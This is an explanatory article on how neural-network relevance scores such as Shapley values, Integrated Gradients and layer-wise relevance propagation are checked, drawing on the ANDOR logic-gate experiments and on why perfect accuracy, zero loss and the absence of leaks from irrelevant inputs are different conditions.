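# Testing relevance scores on neural networks with zero error, and why such networks are hard to obtain

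## Relevance scores and how they are checked

A neural network takes a list of inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a patient's record, and computes a prediction from them using many adjustable numbers called weights. Even someone who can inspect every weight usually cannot tell why one photograph or patient got a particular prediction. Relevance scores, also called attribution or saliency scores, are a common way to address this. Each score is a number meant to express how much one input contributed to one prediction. For images, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. A doctor might use the heatmap to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer might use it to check whether a network relies on something it should ignore.

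Many procedures, here called scoring methods, produce relevance scores. They often disagree, and deciding which to trust is harder than running them. One idea is to test them on a network with zero error. When a score looks wrong, the fault may lie in the method or in the network, and using a network that makes no mistakes might rule out the second possibility. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) prompted this idea by reporting suspicious scores in networks that classified every test case correctly.

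### Outputs, decisions and loss

A classifier is a network that sorts its inputs into classes. With two classes, it computes a single real number, called the output, and compares it with a threshold to choose a class, called the decision. If the threshold is zero, outputs of 0.1 and 3 both give the positive class, and an output of −0.1 gives the negative one. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct.

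Training minimises a loss, an error function computed from the output, rather than maximising accuracy directly. A tiny adjustment to the weights usually changes no decisions, so the number of wrong decisions cannot be used to choose between adjustments. A typical loss is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where y is the correct label, coded as 1 or −1, and f(x) is the output. For an example whose label is 1, the loss is about 0.64 when the output is 0.1 and about 0.05 when the output is 3, although the decision is right both times. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy and very different outputs. This matters for relevance scores because the methods described below work on the output and do not use the threshold.

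A small task shows how relevance scores work. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each either −1 or 1, which makes eight valid input combinations. The correct label is x1 OR x2, which is 1 if at least one of x1 and x2 is 1, and −1 if both are −1. The label never depends on x3, so x3 is an irrelevant input. Suppose a function f always returns exactly the correct label. At (1, 1, 1) its output is 1, and a scoring method has to divide the credit for that output among the three inputs.

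### Four scoring methods

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide the proceeds of joint work among the players. Here the inputs are the players. The calculation starts with every input hidden, reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far the expected output moves at each step, and averages those movements over all possible orders. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the idea to single predictions of a classifier, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it the popular family of methods known as SHAP. The score of input i is

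$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all n inputs and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

To get v(S), Štrumbelj and Kononenko average the output over every value that the hidden inputs could take, with equal weight. In the OR task, with nothing revealed, the output is 1 in three quarters of the cases and −1 in the rest, an average of 0.5. Revealing that x1 is 1 settles the matter and lifts the expected output to 1, after which revealing x2 adds nothing. If x2 comes first, x2 collects the whole 0.5 and x1 gets nothing. Each of them comes before the other in half of all orders, so each scores 0.25. Revealing x3 never moves the expected output, and x3 scores 0. The three scores add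 up to 0.5, the distance from the average output to the output at (1, 1, 1). Štrumbelj and Kononenko worked through the two-input version with labels 0 and 1 and got 1/8 for each input; the labels here lie twice as far apart, which doubles the scores. The same calculation for the other inputs gives these values:

| x1 | x2 | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
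| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |

A negative score means that the input's value pulled the output down.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up to the output, only Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that an input's score must not fall when a change to the model increases that input's contribution. But the theorem takes v as given and leaves open how to represent a hidden input, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. *The Explanation Game* (2019) found that existing approaches draw values for the hidden inputs from different distributions, only some of which depend on the values of the visible inputs. In the OR task these distributions are the same if all eight inputs are equally common. Other methods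 replace hidden inputs with fixed baseline values, and their scores depend on the baseline chosen. At the input (1, 1, 1), the baseline (−1, −1, −1) gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, while the baseline (1, 1, 1) gives 0 for everything. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral baseline.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input moves slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero even though x made all the difference. The remedy is to add up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual input x:

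$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that its inventors call completeness.

The straight line runs through points that are not valid inputs, so networks that agree on every valid input can get different Integrated Gradients scores. For example, the formulas (1 + x1 + x2 − x1·x2)/2 and 1 − max(0, −x1 − x2) both agree with OR on all eight valid inputs. From the baseline (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the first gives scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0, the same as the Shapley values. The second gives 0 for all three inputs, because its output is 1 along the whole line.

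The two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley calculation gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. They had argued that only Integrated Gradients satisfies certain conditions, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then provided new sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. The Shapley calculation also has a theorem in its favour, so the theorems do not establish which method is better.

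*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces layer-wise relevance propagation. The method divides the network's output among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. A unit with relevance 3 that received 4 from one unit and 2 from another passes 2 to the first and 1 to the second. *What is relevant in a text document?* sets out the principle that the total stays the same from layer to layer. In practice, users mix several versions of the rule, and the scores depend on the network's internal wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different scores.

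Permutation importance is the simplest of the four. It shuffles the values of one input among the examples, leaves the other inputs alone and records how much the output changes. At (1, 1, 1), a new value for x1 changes nothing because x2 is still 1, and likewise for x2. All three inputs therefore score 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this case to argue against methods that disturb one input at a time, since such methods would assign no importance to either input in "1 OR 1". Averaging over all eight combinations of input values partly fixes this, because shuffling x1 then changes the output in about a quarter of cases, while shuffling x3 never does.

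Even when the function is known exactly, x1 may therefore score 0, 0.25 or 1 for the same prediction. The score of x3 varies much less. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance all give exactly 0 to an input that the function ignores everywhere, which makes irrelevant inputs attractive for testing. However, a trained network may still use x3 even though the task does not require it.

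### Why checking is hard

On real data, the disagreements are harder to dismiss as differences in definition. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four scoring methods on a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. SHAP scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence for diabetes. Nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to check these two answers against.

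People usually check relevance scores against human expectations instead. If the heatmap highlights the bird and not the branch, the method looks good. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that this rewards plausible scores, which convince people, rather than faithful ones, which reflect what the network does. The paper's experiment used a language model trained to answer multiple-choice questions about a text, with an accuracy of 65.7%. When the researchers blanked out the questions, the model still gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases. For many of these predictions, a faithful method might give the question little relevance, and it would then fail a test based on human annotations because a person would call the question indispensable.

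A second kind of check alters the inputs with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. It needs no human opinion, but Ju and colleagues observe that this procedure is itself a scoring method, so the check measures how closely two methods resemble each other. They compared three methods on a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. Each method came first under a different way of altering the words: deleting them, replacing them with likely alternatives, or overwriting them with a neutral filler. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, add that the check fails on OR. When two inputs are active, altering the first leaves the output unchanged, so that input appears useless. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given up on such tests because they could not separate the effects of unnatural data, a faulty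 network and a faulty method.

### The task reference and the network reference

Synthetic tasks help in checking relevance scores because their designers know the rule behind the labels. But "the correct scores" can still mean two things. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour.

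The task reference consists of the relevance scores, or just the list of relevant inputs, implied by the rule that generated the labels. For the OR task, it lists x1 and x2 as relevant and x3 as irrelevant. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes a larger example, a benchmark that pairs 10,000 computer-generated scenes of simple objects with about 140,000 questions. A small program computes the answer to each question, and the objects that the program uses are the relevant ones. Any such reference stays the same whichever network is being tested, a weakness that Rawal and colleagues regard as disqualifying.

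The network reference consists of the relevance that follows from what the network itself does when someone changes its inputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the reference score of a component as

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where S_j is a group of inputs and x∖S_j is the same example after an intervention on that group. In their image test the examples are silhouettes of artificial birds, and the intervention removes a part such as the beak or the wings. The reference exists for bad networks as well as good ones. One of their models reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 1 as the best value) of only 0.63, and they could still compute what each component contributed to its output.

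The choice of intervention can still bias the result. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one input by a single step on a scale of 100, which measures something close to a slope. The plain gradient then had a similarity of 0.98 out of 1 to the reference, and Integrated Gradients reached 0.64. In the silhouette test, where the intervention removes whole parts, both scored about 0.38. The gradient probably did well on the tables in large part because it resembles the reference, a problem that Ju and colleagues described.

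On small tasks, an evaluator can build a more thorough network reference by trying every combination of inputs. In the OR example, changing x1 alone at (1, 1, 1) has no effect, but changing x1 and x2 together moves the output from 1 to −1, so the pair matters. To test x3, the evaluator compares the outputs for its two values under each of the four settings of x1 and x2. If the outputs match in all four comparisons, the network's output does not depend on x3 for any valid input. This test does not require a scoring method.

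The two references differ when a network learns a rule other than the task's. Suppose that a network computes x1 OR x3 by mistake. It decides six of the eight inputs correctly, including (1, 1, 1), where its Shapley values are 0.25, 0 and 0.25. These scores are badly wrong by the task reference, since they give 0.25 to the irrelevant input and 0 to x2, which is relevant. They are right by the network reference, because x2 has no influence on this network.

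## The logic-gate experiments that raised the question

The OR task in the previous section has eight rows and a single gate. In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) built ANDOR, a family of larger tasks of the same kind, and tested scoring methods on networks that had learned them. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* extended the experiments a month later, in January 2025, and contains the remark about zero error. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) then presented the original work at DSAA, a data science conference, as *Evaluating Interpretability using Logical Relations*, and in a new abstract they called the resulting interpretations unreliable.

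### Tasks made of gates

Most ANDOR tasks have two layers of logic. In the lower layer, AND, OR and XOR gates each turn a few inputs into true or false. An XOR gate here outputs true when exactly one of its inputs is true. A top gate, which can also be AND, OR or XOR, combines the results into the label. Another block of inputs feeds no gate, so its inputs are irrelevant by construction. Schwenke and Atzmueller call this block the baseline because it shows how a method scores inputs that carry no information. It is unrelated to the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

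In the smallest of the original tasks, each gate has two inputs with the values −1 (false) and 1 (true). If the top gate is AND, the label is

$$(a_1 \text{ AND } a_2)\ \text{ AND }\ (o_1 \text{ OR } o_2)\ \text{ AND }\ (x_1 \text{ XOR } x_2)$$

and two more inputs, b1 and b2, are irrelevant. Eight inputs with two values each make 256 rows. A version with three inputs per gate and three irrelevant inputs has 4,096 rows. Another version keeps the eight inputs but allows four values, −1, −0.333, 0.333 and 1, which makes 65,536 rows. In that version −0.333 and 1 count as true and the other two as false, so a network has to learn that the meaning flips back and forth as the number rises.

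Schwenke and Atzmueller generate every row. In the complete table, each setting of b1 and b2 occurs equally often with each setting of the other inputs, so the irrelevant inputs have no statistical connection to the label or to anything else. Photographs and texts never offer this guarantee. The complete table also makes it possible to list, for every row, the smallest sets of inputs that settle the answer. For a single gate these are:

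| Gate | Result | Inputs that settle the result |
|---|---|---|
| AND | true | all of them |
| AND | false | any one that is false |
| OR | true | any one that is true |
| OR | false | all of them |
| XOR | true | all of them |
| XOR | false | all of them if all are false, otherwise any two that are true |

The information in the inputs is complementary when all of them are needed to determine the label, and redundant when any one of several is enough. In the redundant case, a scoring method only has to pick out one of those inputs. In the formula above, a row with a1 = −1 has the label false whatever the other seven inputs are, so a1 alone determines the label.

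These sets come from the rule behind the labels, so they are a task reference. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that they also apply to the network, because a network that fully understands the task must follow one of the possible lines of reasoning. Its scores should therefore match at least one of the sets. They use 100% accuracy as the sign of full understanding, and they object to earlier tests on logical data in which the models made mistakes or the data left out some input combinations.

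The 2024 experiments used nine datasets, pairing each of three top gates with each of the three versions just described. In 2025, Schwenke and Atzmueller added twelve simpler datasets to see which kinds of logic cause problems. Nine of these join two gates of the same type under a top gate, and three consist of a single gate with four inputs.

### Training, scoring and retraining

The 2025 experiments used two types of small network. One was a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, with two blocks of layers. The other was a two-layer transformer, the design behind current language models, which computes attention weights that set how strongly each input position draws on the others. Each type had four configurations. With 21 datasets and two ways of dividing the rows into training and test data, this made 336 experiments.

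In the main split, the networks were trained on 80% or 90% of the rows and tested on the rest. The labels are imbalanced, with the formula above true in only 24 of its 256 rows. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore copied rows of the rarer class in the training data until both classes were equally common, but left the test set unchanged. In the other split, the networks were trained and tested on the same complete table, so they had seen every row.

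Fourteen methods then produced relevance scores for the trained networks. Backpropagation-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), work backwards from the output through the layers. GradCAM and related methods use the activity of one internal layer. Perturbation-based methods alter the inputs and record only how the output changes. They include permutation importance and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. For transformers, the attention weights can also serve as scores.

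Schwenke and Atzmueller tested how much information the high-scoring inputs contain by masking the rest. In each row, they replaced every input that scored no higher than the best-scoring irrelevant input with a placeholder. They then trained a new network on the masked rows and measured how well it predicted the labels. They needed a new network because the original was not trained on placeholders, so its mistakes might come from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

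Most of the study's 404,880 trained networks came from the retraining. Each of the 336 experiments used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five networks on different portions of the data, and this implies only 1,680 original or "base" networks. About 75% of the base networks reached 100% accuracy. The main results cover only networks that did so on held-out test rows. This is fairly easy on the smallest of the original tasks, because a tenth of 256 rows is about 26, and only two or three of those would have the rarer label when the top gate is AND or OR. The 2024 study was much smaller, with 144 experiments, 12 scoring methods, 33,600 networks and 233 base networks at 100% test accuracy.

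### Two measures of failure

The measure called "needed information below baseline" counts the rows in which a scoring method ranks a needed input below an irrelevant one. For example, an AND gate is true only when both its inputs are 1, so both are needed to explain a true output. If they score 0.6 and 0.1, and two irrelevant inputs score 0.2 and 0.05, the row counts as a failure because 0.1 is less than 0.2. Someone who kept only the inputs that scored above all the irrelevant ones would miss one of the two inputs that make the gate true.

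Whether a result counts as a failure can depend on how negative scores are treated. In the OR task of the previous section, the exact function has Shapley values of −0.75, −0.75 and 0 at the input (−1, −1, 1), so both needed inputs rank below the irrelevant one, but above it if the minus signs are dropped. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three treatments for each method and kept the one that gave the fewest failures: leaving the scores unchanged, setting negative scores to zero, and dropping the minus signs. Integrated Gradients did best without minus signs, while KernelSHAP and permutation importance did best with negative scores set to zero. This choice favours the methods, so the remaining failures are unlikely to be due to a harsh treatment of negative scores.

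"Double class assignment" uses the retrained networks to measure whether a scoring method encodes information about the label in irrelevant inputs. Suppose that two masked rows look the same in all their relevant inputs, for instance because only a1 = 1 remains in both. They differ only in the irrelevant block, where b1 is masked in one row and b2 in the other. If the retrained network labels one row true and the other false, it must have used the irrelevant block to tell them apart. But b1 and b2 contained no information about the label before masking. The information must have come from the scoring method, whose scores for b1 and b2 depended on the class and determined which of them was masked.

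This is the "full" version of the measure. It needs a lower masking threshold because the usual one removes every irrelevant input, leaving none that could differ. Schwenke and Atzmueller used thresholds of 100%, 80% and 50% of the row's average score, and counted only rows on which the original and retrained networks agree. A "minimal" version applies the same idea to gates that do not decide the current row but could matter in others.

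### What the methods got wrong

No method passed. The figures below, from Schwenke and Atzmueller, are averages over all datasets for base networks with 100% accuracy on held-out rows. The first column of figures weights both classes equally, so a method cannot score well just by handling the common class.

| Scoring method | Needed information below baseline (%) | Full double class assignment (%) | Minimal double class assignment (%) |
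|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26.4 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| LRP-Rollout | 34.8 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| Permutation importance | 35.1 | 14.3 | 46.1 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2 | 6.4 | 31.4 |
| LRP-Full | 46.0 | 31.1 | 43.1 |
| Attention | 48.1 | 11.5 | 20.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 50.4 | 19.8 | 40.2 |
| LRP-Transformer CLS | 53.0 | 17.7 | 29.7 |

LRP-Full is the classic form of layer-wise relevance propagation. LRP-Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers, and LRP-Transformer CLS gets its scores through an extra input added to the transformer. The six methods not shown fall between the extremes in the first two numeric columns.

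Even Integrated Gradients, the best method on needed information, failed on about a quarter of rows. Random scores would fail to rank two needed inputs above two irrelevant ones 83% of the time. If either of the two relevant inputs were enough, random scores would fail half the time. The datasets mix these cases in different proportions, so there is no single chance level, but a failure rate near 50% is poor on tasks this simple.

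The measures also rank the methods differently. KernelSHAP has the lowest rate of full double class assignment, meaning it rarely gives irrelevant inputs scores that reveal the class, but it misses needed inputs in 45.2% of cases. Comparisons between methods are also rough because attention and two of the LRP variants in the table work only on transformers, so their averages come from a different set of networks than those of Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP.

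Every method had trouble with XOR. In an XOR gate, the effect of one input reverses when the other changes, and a single score per input cannot represent this. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue for also scoring pairs of inputs. Most methods also did worse when the answer required complementary information than when any one of several inputs was enough, though GradCAM and GradCAM++ showed the opposite pattern.

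Full double class assignment was rare for many methods on the simpler datasets, but it occurred for every method on the datasets that combine all three gate types. Those datasets are also the largest, and Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that size may be a crucial factor, so the result does not show that complex logic alone is responsible. They mention the argument that such effects occur because the networks are not robust enough, and that more robust training would reduce them. They reply that scoring methods should work on every network, because robustness is hard to verify.

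A third test supports the claim that scores carry hidden information. Schwenke and Atzmueller used the truth tables to calculate what share of labels could be deduced with certainty from the inputs left after masking, and compared it with the accuracy of the retrained networks. The networks did much better, and the average gap ranged from 22.3 percentage points for Integrated Gradients to 53.8 for GradCAM++. Part of the gap could come from sensible guessing, since a half-masked AND gate is more likely to be false than true. Allowing for such guesses reduces the gap to 14.0 points for Integrated Gradients, and from 40.4 to 3.5 for permutation importance. Schwenke and Atzmueller concluded in 2024 that scoring methods act as encoders, putting information about the class into the order of the scores, where someone who reads high scores as "important" would not find it. They left open whether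 the cause is a bias in the methods, an effect of the network's internal workings, or the loss from compressing too much information into one number per input.

The 2025 study added a test across rows. For each class, Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged the scores that each input value received at each position, then used the averages as weights to predict the network's decisions. Attention did well on this test, matching the network's decisions in 76.5% of cases when the weights applied to pairs of inputs, although it was among the weaker methods at ranking inputs within a row. Integrated Gradients reached 63.4%. A score of 5 may therefore mean different things in different rows, even for a method that ranks the inputs within each row fairly well. Integrated Gradients and LRP-Rollout tied for first in the overall ranking, and attention came third.

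### The correlated scores and the call for zero error

Schwenke and Atzmueller's remark about zero error came from another calculation, the Pearson correlation between each irrelevant input's score and each relevant input's score. This correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Because b1 and b2 are independent of all other inputs and never affect the label, their scores should not correlate with those of a1 or x2.

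The statistically significant correlations were high on average in most groups of datasets, but few correlations were significant on the small datasets, and the averages include base networks that made mistakes. On the largest datasets, more of the correlations were significant, and the methods ranked in a similar order. Nearly all backpropagation-based methods had high correlations. GradCAM and its relatives were in the middle, and perturbation-based methods were lower. Attention had the lowest correlation in nearly all groups, with very few significant cases.

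This measure differs from the two failure measures. If the score of b1 rises from 0.01 to 0.02 whenever that of a1 rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the correlation is perfect, but b1 never comes close to outranking a1. Conversely, attention had low correlations but still missed needed inputs in 48.1% of cases.

Schwenke and Atzmueller take the correlations as support for the view that the network's internal representation of the task is imperfect but good enough for 100% accuracy. They expect the real-valued output to shift slightly when an irrelevant input changes. Such a shift, or leak, might move the output from 2.9 to 3.1 without affecting any decision, but scoring methods would still detect it.

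The differences between the families of methods fit this account. Backpropagation-based methods use the network's interior the most and had the highest correlations, while perturbation-based methods, which use only the output, had much lower ones. Schwenke and Atzmueller apply similar reasoning to KernelSHAP. Based on earlier work with linear synthetic data, they expected SHAP methods to capture simple AND and OR tasks completely, but the methods did not. They suspect this is because the networks' outputs are complicated and non-linear even when the task is simple, so a method that divides the output into one contribution per input has to simplify complexity that is not in the task.

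The study does not measure leaks directly. All its measures start from scores or from masked rows, and none compares a network's outputs on two rows that differ only in b1. The correlations could therefore come from leaks in the network, from the scoring methods, or from both. The training data may also contribute. For comparison, Schwenke and Atzmueller trained random forests, models made of many decision trees, on the same tasks. On the smaller datasets, these gave the irrelevant inputs surprisingly high importance. Schwenke and Atzmueller do not know why, and acknowledge that the cause could also limit the evaluation of the neural networks. Holding out some rows and copying others may have disturbed the exact balance of the complete table, so that b1 correlates with the label by chance in the training data.

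Schwenke and Atzmueller write that "models with 0 error (in train, validation and test) are needed" to examine the correlations further. Validation here means the rows used to check a network during its development. They add that such models are very hard to create, but do not explain why. In discussing limitations at the end of the paper, they note that even the networks with perfect accuracy contain small errors, because their real-valued outputs do not match the labels exactly, and that irrelevant inputs may affect those outputs in unknown ways. The comparison with the minimal sets of needed inputs therefore approximates how the network reaches its outputs, and a better approximation would require the error function itself to be zero.

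But they argue that these small errors do not excuse the scoring methods, because the network still reaches the correct decision in every row and could not do so without having learned the basics of the task. A good method should therefore still give the relevant inputs the highest scores, and their assumptions about good scores remain valid. They are less sure about the correlations, which might reflect real processes inside the network, and left them out of their ranking because they could not say what result to expect.

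These two positions are in some tension. If a zero-error network is needed to interpret the correlations, the networks in the study may be partly responsible for the strange scores, and some of those scores may accurately reflect leaks. If correct decisions are enough to expect good scores, the strange scores are due to the methods, and a zero-error network would add little.

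## Different things "zero error" can mean

Whether a zero-error network would help test relevance scores depends on which error is zero. Researchers use "zero error" in at least two ways. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) defines training error as the share of wrong decisions on the training data, and reserves "training loss" for functions such as cross-entropy. *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020) uses "zero training error" more strictly, to mean that every output equals its target value.

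Neither definition mentions irrelevant inputs, although the suspicious scores in the ANDOR experiments concern exactly those. It helps to separate five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Perfect training accuracy | The network makes no wrong decision on the training set. |
| Perfect accuracy | The network makes no wrong decision on any valid input. |
| Zero loss | The loss is zero on every valid input. |
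| No leak | The output never changes when only an irrelevant input changes, either at valid inputs or between them. |
| No internal response | No unit inside the network changes when only an irrelevant input changes. |

"Between them" refers to points such as x3 = 0 in the OR task. These points have no label, but the network still computes an output for them, and Integrated Gradients uses the gradients there.

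### Perfect on the training set or perfect everywhere

If the training labels are correct, a network with perfect accuracy also has perfect training accuracy, but a network with perfect training accuracy can still be wrong on other inputs. For example, the network from the first section that computes x1 OR x3 instead of x1 OR x2 is wrong only at (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). If the training set contains only the other six inputs, this network has zero training error, even though it ignores the relevant input x2 and uses the irrelevant input x3.

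Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known demonstration of this gap in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, still reached 100% training accuracy, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about as well as guessing. With the true labels and otherwise comparable settings, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. Training accuracy was identical for a network that had learned something about the photographs and one that had only memorised arbitrary labels. AlexNet, an older design, reached a training accuracy of 99.82% on the random labels, and a larger Inception network reached 95.20% on about a million images with random labels from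 1,000 classes.

Many functions fit any given training set perfectly but disagree on other inputs. Researchers still dispute why training so often finds one that also works on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review explanations in which training favors simple functions, and object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new data. An evaluator therefore cannot infer perfect accuracy on all inputs from perfect training accuracy, and has to check the inputs outside the training set.

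This is easy on a small synthetic task, because a computer can run a small network on every row of even the largest ANDOR table in moments. In the runs where Schwenke and Atzmueller trained and tested networks on the complete table, perfect training accuracy meant perfect accuracy on every possible input. In the 2024 study, irrelevant inputs in these runs still revealed the class about as often as in the runs with held-out rows, or somewhat more often. But the comparison included networks that made mistakes, so it does not isolate the effect of perfect accuracy.

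Checking every row does not show how a network arrives at its answers. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels for n examples with d inputs each. The smallest of the original ANDOR tables has 256 rows and eight inputs, so a network with 520 weights could store the whole table, whether or not the labels followed a rule. Perfect accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of a full understanding of the task than Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest.

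Perfect accuracy also requires that each valid input has a single correct label. If two patients with identical records can have different diagnoses, any network will be wrong about some patients. More generally, Sterkenburg and colleagues note that noise in the labels sets a minimum error rate for any model. A search for zero-error networks is therefore mostly limited to artificial tasks.

### Network A is always right and still leaks

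Even perfect accuracy leaves room for a leak. Consider a network, called network A from here on, with the output

$$f_A(x) = \mathrm{OR}(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

where OR(x1, x2) is 1 or −1, as before. When the label is 1, the output is 1.3 or 0.7, depending on x3. When the label is −1, it is −0.7 or −1.3. The output is always on the correct side of zero, so all eight decisions are right.

The output still differs from the label by 0.3 on every input, which gives a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Changing x3 from −1 to 1 moves the output by 0.6 (the leak), so a scoring method is correct to give x3 a non-zero score for network A.

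Zero squared error on all valid inputs would remove this leak. Two valid inputs that differ only in x3 have the same label, because the label never depends on x3. With zero squared error, the network's output equals the label for both inputs, so the two outputs are equal.

A slightly longer calculation covers errors that are small but not zero. Let e and e′ be the differences between output and label at the two inputs. Since the labels are the same, the leak is e − e′, and

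$$\frac{e^2 + e'^2}{2} = \left(\frac{e + e'}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e - e'}{2}\right)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the pair. The right side splits it into the error that the two inputs share and the error due to the leak, so the leak cannot exceed twice the square root of the average squared error. Network A's leak equals this limit, which is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. A network with the output 0.7·OR(x1, x2) has the same squared error of 0.09 on every input but no leak. All of its error comes from outputs that are too small.

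A network with a squared error of 0.09 can therefore have a large leak or none. But the limit on the leak shrinks as the squared error does. If the squared error is at most 0.000001 on every valid input, no leak at valid inputs can exceed 0.002.

### Hinge loss and cross-entropy set no such limit

Training often uses losses that reward outputs for being far on the correct side of the threshold, rather than for matching the label. One example is the hinge loss:

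$$\max(0,\ 1 - y \cdot f(x))$$

Hinge loss is zero whenever the output is at least 1 on the correct side. The function 2·OR(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3 has outputs of 2.3, 1.7, −1.7 and −2.3, so its hinge loss is zero on all eight inputs, but it still has a leak of 0.6. A more extreme case is 100·OR(x1, x2) + 99·x3, whose outputs are 199, 1, −1 and −199. Its hinge loss is also zero on all eight inputs, although x3 affects the output almost as much as the two relevant inputs together.

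Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the same as the logistic loss from the first section when there are two classes. It is never exactly zero for finite outputs, but it can get arbitrarily close to zero as the outputs grow. Multiplying all of network A's outputs by a positive number k doesn't change its decisions. On the weakest inputs, where x3 pushes the output away from the correct answer, the margin is 0.7k and the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−0.7k)). This loss falls from 0.40 at k = 1 to 0.0009 at k = 10 and 0.0000008 at k = 20. Meanwhile, the leak grows in proportion to the output, from 0.6 to 6 and then 12.

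The next table gives the largest loss on any of the eight valid inputs, together with the leak:

| Output | Squared error | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.7·OR | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| OR + 0.3·x3 (network A) | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 2·OR + 0.3·x3 | 1.69 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 10·(OR + 0.3·x3) | 144 | 0 | 0.0009 | 6 |
| 20·(OR + 0.3·x3) | 625 | 0 | 0.0000008 | 12 |

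Network A multiplied by ten has a cross-entropy more than 300 times lower than that of the function that returns exactly the correct labels. The comparison is partly unfair, since 10·OR would have a lower loss than either, about 0.00005. Removing the leak reduces the cross-entropy if the scale stays fixed, but increasing the scale also reduces it, so an evaluator cannot tell from a low value which of the two has happened.

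Training does increase the scale of a network's outputs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a classifier makes no mistakes on its training data, multiplying all its outputs by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) observed this growth in small networks learning arithmetic. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the weight updates pointed largely in a direction that enlarges the outputs without changing any decision. These results explain how the loss can keep falling while a leak remains the same fraction of the output, but they do not establish that trained networks have leaks as large as network A's.

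The same caution applies to loss values on real data. An appendix to *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020), entitled "Zero training error is not zero loss", gives the example of VGG-16, an image-recognition network that reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but still had a cross-entropy of about 0.001. Network A multiplied by ten has a similar loss on its weakest inputs and a leak of 6.

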